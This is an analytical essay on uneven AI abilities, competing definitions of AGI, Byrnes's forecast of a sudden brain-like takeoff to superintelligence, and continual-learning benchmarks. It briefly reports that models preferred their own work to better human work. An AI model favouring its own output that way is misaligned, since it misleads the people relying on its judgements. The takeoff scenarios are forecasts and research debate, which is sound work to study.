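Mineault and colleagues propose recording people as they think aloud, tracking their eye movements and measuring their brain activity, then training models on the results. About 500 hours of data would be enough for a first trial. Nobody has yet shown that this would work, and recent progress suggests that some of it may be unnecessary. One of their main examples of something people do better was learning the rules of an unfamiliar game, but GPT-6 Astra overtook the typical person at this a month after their paper came out. Other evidence fits their explanation well.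 In Epoch's November trials, models still preferred their own work to better human work, which is the sort of poor self-monitoring that Mineault and colleagues describe.

Rewards also make abilities uneven, because training most easily strengthens skills that a program can check. But an automatic check is only useful if somebody spends training effort on the task. Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, treat that effort as a fixed budget. Each update to a model's weights improves some abilities more than others, depending on how closely it matches the change each ability needs. An ability that contributes little to the training objective gets little of the budget.

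Uneven development effort creates a smaller gap between abilities when they share parts. In an invented example, developers spend 90 units of effort on programming and 10 on visual judgement. If the two abilities have nothing in common, they improve by 90 and 10. If half of the effort spent on each also benefits the other, they improve by 95 and 55. The overlap raises both scores together, as a common factor would, but leaves a gap of 40 instead of 80.

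Shu and Wei's main result follows almost directly from their assumption that an ability improves roughly in proportion to its share of the effort, and they did not test it on real models. They also concede that a model's performance can be divided into abilities in more than one way. But developers could check their theory's prediction that an uneven division of effort early in training should predict later unevenness better than a model's size does.

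These explanations lead to different expectations about how long a weakness will last. If developers have neglected a weakness, it may disappear soon after one of them decides to work on it. If the necessary information is missing from the data, somebody has to collect it first. The rapid progress on unfamiliar games looks more like the first case, but nobody outside the companies knows how much they trained their models for such games.

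### Whether current models are general or superhuman

People who agree about what a model can do may still disagree about whether it is an AGI, because they combine its strengths and weaknesses differently. Chilson and Schwitzgebel discuss several definitions, some of them from the philosopher Susan Schneider. The last column shows how each one applies to the best models of late 2026.

| Label | Requirement | Does it fit? |
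|---|---|---|
| General intelligence in the loose sense | Uses many kinds of information and responds flexibly to new situations | Yes |
| AGI, as Google DeepMind defined it in 2025 | At least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks | Depends on how one counts tasks |
| Schneider's "strict AGI" | Indistinguishable from a normal person on ordinary cognitive tasks | No |
| Schneider's "savant" AI | Superhuman in restricted areas and far below people in others | Partly, since the strong areas are very broad |
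| Bostrom's superintelligence | Greatly exceeds the best people in virtually all domains | No |

The DeepMind definition is the hardest to apply, because there is no agreed list of cognitive tasks. A tester could defend a list taken from university courses, which would consist largely of things that models do well. The tester could also defend a list of what a person does between waking up and arriving at work, which would include many quick judgements about objects and other people that are harder for models.

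Chilson and Schwitzgebel propose the term "strange intelligence" for a system that mixes superhuman insight with errors few people would make. They conclude that an obvious mistake doesn't by itself show that a system lacks general intelligence, and that an excellent result on one kind of test, such as an IQ test, doesn't show broad ability. Both warnings are sensible, but the first has limits. Although one misjudged bookcase proves very little, failures on nearly half of a test of everyday scenes are good evidence of a real weakness.

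Some people expected a system that fits neither end of the scale. Brundage's review quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who suggested in 2015 that growing complexity might stop AI near human intelligence. Computers would then be about as smart as people but have quick access to far more knowledge, which Bengio considered very different from superintelligence. This description fits the chatbots of 2023 fairly well. The proofs of 2026 are strong evidence against such a limit in mathematics, but there could still be one in other fields.

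Uneven abilities also change what it means to pass human level quickly. Suppose different abilities reach an ordinary human standard at various times between 2020 and 2035, and each takes three more years to go far beyond the best people. The system first matches people at everything in 2035 and is superhuman at everything in 2038. Someone who looked only at those two dates would see AI go from human level to superintelligence in three years, much as Bostrom expected. But the system would have been superhuman at some things since 2023 and worse than people at others until 2035, so for 12 years nobody could have placed it clearly above or below human level.

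## Whether language models are only a passing stage

No language model is a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition, so his defenders can say that GPT-6 Astra is no test of his forecasts, because they were about a different kind of system.

The defence helps some forecasts more than others. Yudkowsky expected even the first broadly capable AI to need little hardware, and he was wrong about that, whatever comes next. Forecasts about what a superintelligence will want, or how suddenly it will appear, are still open. But a useful defence has to explain why language models, capable as they are, would be a poor guide to their successors, since anyone can claim that superintelligence is yet to come. Steven Byrnes gives the most developed explanation in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025).

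### Byrnes's argument

Byrnes starts by noting that people can found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in annual revenue without any wiser being to guide them. No AI in 2025 could do this without repeated human help, and Byrnes believes that language models never will, however much developers train them or improve the software around them. The rest of his essay depends on this belief, but he doesn't argue for it there.

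Byrnes then argues that a much better learning method exists, because the brain uses one. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, consists of about 100 million similar units, and he thinks they all run more or less the same learning method, which starts with almost no built-in knowledge. Humans have only about 25,000 genes, which also have to specify the rest of the body, so the method can't take long to describe. Yet with this one design people invented farming, science and rockets. He concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack.

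The brain shows that such a method is possible, but not that anyone will find it soon or that a short description makes it easy to get working. The basic recipe for a language model is also short, and getting good results from it still took years of engineering.

Byrnes also guesses that an AI built this way could run at human level and human speed on one gaming graphics card, and that training it would take less than a thousandth of the computation used to train a language model in 2022. GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and a thousandth of that is 2 × 10²². Ten H100 chips, each running at its peak of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, would finish in 23 days. If he is right, tens of thousands of groups worldwide could afford to train a superintelligence.

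Finally, he expects very fast improvement once the method does anything impressive. He estimates that getting from there to superintelligence will take two years or less and 0 to 30 person-years of work, whereas *AI 2027* envisions millions of person-years. Language models got much of their ability quickly by imitating people, and he thinks this makes it hard for them to go much further. A system that doesn't imitate has to reach human understanding by itself, and whatever gets it that far should take it well beyond. AlphaGo Zero learned Go without imitating people, and it didn't slow down when it reached the level of the best players.

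Together these premises revive much of what Yudkowsky expected in 2008: a small group, cheap hardware, little warning and one AI far ahead of everyone else. Bostrom, too, has said that a sudden discovery in a basement was possible. Byrnes's forecast doesn't depend on recursive self-improvement, because he thinks an AI able to do excellent AI research would already have made the jump that matters.

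The new AI would also have different strengths and weaknesses. It might start out knowing nothing about cryptocurrency, for example, but after a day of reading and experimenting it would understand the subject better than any expert.

The conclusion needs all four premises. Someone who gave each an independent 60% chance of being true would give all four together only 13%. The premises aren't independent, since a simple method is more likely to be cheap and quick to improve, but all four together are still less likely than any one of them alone.

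### Objections and replies

One objection is that somebody would probably have found such a powerful method already, given the rewards. Byrnes concedes that breakthroughs of this kind are rare, but notes that wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin could have been invented years earlier than they were. His other example was the Riemann hypothesis, then still unproved despite a million-dollar prize. The eventual proof partly supports him, because it shows that an answer can go undiscovered for well over a century. But AI was involved in finding the proof, so it also supports people who expect AI to find the next learning method.

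A second objection is that new technologies usually start out weak and improve publicly. Before anyone has the complete method, somebody should have a worse but useful version, and investors would notice it. Byrnes replies that language models have raised the standard for getting noticed. If an early version of the new method could do what GPT-3 did, nobody would buy it. The method would look like another obscure research field until it could do something language models couldn't, and by then it would be nearly finished. This reply is coherent, but it means that until then the world would look the same whether or not such a method existed.

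He offers some evidence in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), where he argues that researchers quickly get close to the best a learning method can do. Training a model as good as GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and seven years later it cost $73, about 600 times less. His rough breakdown is

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better learning methods) × 2.5 (more efficient code) × 8 (better data) = 600

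Only the middle two factors, which together give a 12.5-fold gain, resemble the slow improvement that could delay a new method. Byrnes says he is no expert on training language models and the comparison is fairly weak evidence. His opponents could also cite the same numbers, because that gain took a large industry seven years and far more than 30 person-years of work. Developers might also combine the new method with a language model, which would give the method human knowledge from the start and make its progress more gradual.

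The events of 2026 have most strengthened the objection that language models will reach superintelligence first, or find the new method themselves. Byrnes expected them to help researchers about as much as search engines and programming tools do. Agents already do so much research at OpenAI and Anthropic that this estimate now looks too low. He can still point out that language models are far behind people at inventing new training methods, which is the part he cares about. He also says he isn't sure it matters who finds the method, because he mainly worries about what happens afterwards.

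### How long a new method might take

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander supposes for the sake of argument that language models can't become AGI, and asks how long the wait for something better would be. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that whatever has lasted a years so far will probably last about a years more. A formula that fits his figures gives the chance of a comparable breakthrough within t years as

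t / (a + t)

The chance of an equally important breakthrough within t years is 50% when t equals a, the number of years since the last one, and 25% when t is a third of a. The transformer appeared in 2017, nine years before the essay, so there is a 25% chance of something equally important within three years. For a breakthrough as big as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25% after about five years.

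The answer depends heavily on which breakthrough one picks. Reasoning models date from 2024, so the formula gives a 25% chance of something comparable within eight months. Neural networks date from the 1950s, so the same chance takes more than 20 years to reach. The formula also doesn't show whether the next big idea will be the missing one. But Alexander's argument works against the inference he was targeting, that if AI needs a new method, it must be too far off to worry about. Anyone who expects a long wait has to give a separate reason for it.

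Byrnes would mostly agree, as he guessed in 2025 that the new method was probably 5 to 25 years away. He and Alexander disagree about how it would arrive. Alexander thinks AI companies won't risk switching while bigger language models keep getting better. If progress stalls, he expects a few months of confusion while the companies try ideas they already have, and then "scaling will continue from wherever it left off". The transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT, but developers spent most of that time building up computing power, which they now have. In Byrnes's scenario, the people who discover the method don't need that computing power, and their AI suddenly overtakes language models.

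Recent history fits Alexander's view better than Byrnes's. Large companies developed reasoning models by building on the language models they already had. The best precedent for Byrnes's view is AlexNet, which came from a small university team, but getting from AlexNet to ChatGPT took another ten years and far more computing power.

If Alexander is right, the next systems will probably come from the same few companies and keep most of what language models know, so their abilities would resemble those of today's models with some of the gaps filled. Only Byrnes's view implies a different set of abilities, closer to what people imagined in 2008.

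### Learning on the job

Critics most often say that what language models lack is continual learning, which means acquiring lasting knowledge and skill while working. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) gives a general formula for it:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = U(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, s for everything it stores outside them, such as notes and saved procedures, and e for its latest experience. The rule U updates θ, s or both. Agents in ordinary use update only s.

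In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel noted that companies were paying to train models in one skill after another, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. He argued that this would be pointless if models could soon learn on the job. That is a fair reason to doubt that they will do so in the near future, but a company might reasonably pay for a skill now even if it expected a better learner in two years.

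Byrnes argues in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026) that no amount of notes can replace changes to the weights. He considers a language model trained on text with all trace of linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, removed, and then given several textbooks on the subject to consult. He predicts that it couldn't solve hard problems that go beyond the books. A network does a fixed number of computation steps for each word it writes. Each idea in linear algebra builds on earlier ones, and Byrnes thinks there are too many layers to work through in that many steps. When the model writes the next word, its weights are the same as before, so it has to start again from the first layer. A student with the same books would take weeks or months, but her brain would change as she read.

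A commenter replied that if the model finds a good explanation of a matrix, it can write it down and start from there later, and that reinforcement learning could train it to write explanations that suit it. Byrnes answered that such notes are only another textbook, and that owning unread textbooks doesn't make anyone a mathematician. They disagree about whether any explanation is clear enough for a model to use at a glance, which an experiment could settle.

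*Introducing talkie* (2026) describes a language model that could be used for a rough version of the experiment. It has 13 billion weights and was trained only on text from before 1931, when there were no digital computers. When models like this were shown a few Python programs and asked to write new ones, they did far worse than models trained on the web, but they got some problems right. This is only weak evidence against Byrnes, because a model can write a short program by adapting an example, without understanding much about computers. A fair test would use a much larger model, trained to reason, and problems unlike any of the examples.

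### What tests of continual learning show

To find out how much agents learn from experience, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, compared each system with a version of itself that forgot everything between problems. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with obscure labels and prices in inconsistent formats. It scores more if it makes fewer trial searches, so an agent that remembers how the database works should do better as it goes on. Halfway through, the database changes and some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong. The measure of learning is

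gain = (score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 40 out of 100 without memory and 55 with it therefore has a gain of 25%. The best result across six such tasks was 25.4%, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with access to the full record of its earlier work. When the same model kept notes instead, its gain was 18.2%. One purpose-built memory system gained only 8.6% and cost the most. Agents often held on to early mistakes even after feedback showed they were wrong. The real shortfall is smaller than these percentages suggest, though, because any learner has to tackle the first problems without experience and so could not reach 100%.

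The Continual Learning Exam tested newer models in October. It has 120 tasks based on real jobs. Each task has five assignments, and an agent must pass one to reach the next. The best system, Claude Opus 5 in the Claude Code harness, passed 47.7% of the assignments and finished 23.3% of the tasks, even with feedback and a second try.

Those low scores are little evidence of whether the agent learned. Suppose a system has a constant 75% chance of passing any assignment it reaches. It will finish 0.75⁵, or 24%, of the tasks and pass 46% of all the assignments, which is very close to the actual scores. The agent may have learned nothing along the way, or just enough to keep up as the assignments got harder.

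Both tests kept the weights fixed. Work on changing them during use is growing quickly, and *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey from July, found 87 papers on it. Some methods give a model a periodic "sleep" phase that moves recent experience into its weights. Others give a model extra information, such as a correct solution or a user's next message, and use it to train the same model to do without that information. *Test-Time Adaptation of Reasoning Strategies with Bayesian Nonparametric Memory* (2026) summarises this second group. With one of these methods, models forget less of their old skills when they learn new ones.

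Letting a model learn from its own writing is riskier. In *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training*, Luo, Li and Ghanem (2026) had small models keep updating their weights on text they had just produced. Over about 128,000 words and word fragments, the models got worse at predicting what people write. When a model with fixed weights produced the text instead, more than 98% of the damage disappeared at the two sizes reported, so the damage came mainly from the feedback loop, in which each update also changes the model that produces the next training text. This is a problem for anyone who hopes a model can achieve lasting learning just by being left to think. Byrnes imagines sealing a population of geniuses in a data centre for a century and finding whole new sciences when it opens. Any system that did this would need some way to check its ideas, and Luo and colleagues suggest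 testing each update on independent evidence before keeping it.

The AI researcher Andrew Lampinen is more optimistic in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (2026). Neural networks used to lose old skills when they learned new ones, but large models forget much less, and they already go through several very different stages of training without losing what they learned before. He thinks their main weakness is cumulative learning, where learning one thing makes the next easier to learn. Notes, searches of past work and occasional retraining might be enough to fix this, but the cost and difficulty of updating a model frequently or separately for each user often hold developers back. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) also argues that constant changes to the weights may be unnecessary, though it finds that agents can't yet improve reliably over long periods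 of use.

One of the largest gaps in language models' present abilities could therefore close without a new kind of AI. Unfamiliar games also looked like a lasting weakness until September, although a model can keep a whole game in context, which it can't do with a career. Models may also achieve a lot without closing this gap. Lampinen notes that a language model may learn a new field less efficiently than a mathematician does but can still find something new in it.

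### Testing the defence

Byrnes expects to learn fairly soon whether language models can reach superintelligence. Neither side has published a list of predictions for the next few years, but both sides' arguments imply some.

| Question | If Byrnes is right | If language models lead to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Can AI build a large company alone? | People still have to step in | Agents need less help each year |
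| Can a model master a wholly new field from books and notes? | No, however many notes it keeps | Better models get better at it |
| What happens to the remaining weaknesses? | Some persist until a different AI arrives without them | They shrink or disappear one by one |
| Who finds the next learning method? | Quite possibly a small, obscure group | Large companies, with a lot of help from AI |

The first three rows are the useful ones, because they concern language models themselves and don't require anyone to wait for a superintelligence.

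In 2025 Byrnes wrote that language models' power came almost entirely from imitating human text, with existing human knowledge as a natural ceiling. Models have since proved theorems that no person had managed to prove, which counts against that claim. By March 2026 he was saying instead that models use existing concepts very well but are bad at inventing new ones. This version is more precise and may well be true, since a proof can combine known ideas in a way that nobody had tried. It would be in serious doubt if a model invented a new theory that mathematicians had to study before they could follow its proofs. If Byrnes then revised the limit again, readers would have good reason to trust the new version less.

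The date is much harder to test, because someone who holds Byrnes's view could wait ten years without much reason to reconsider. If "probably 5 to 25 years" means an 80% chance spread evenly over 2030 to 2050, then his view implies an 80% chance that no new method will have appeared by 2035. That outcome would therefore be a surprise of only 0.3 bits. If there is still no new method in 2050, the surprise would be 2.3 bits.

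A forecast about the next stage of AI is informative about present AI only while it rules something out. Byrnes's forecast does, because he names things he thinks language models will never do. If by the early 2030s they run large companies without help and master new fields from books, someone could still insist that true superintelligence will be built in a basement, and might be right. But nothing language models did could any longer count for or against that claim.
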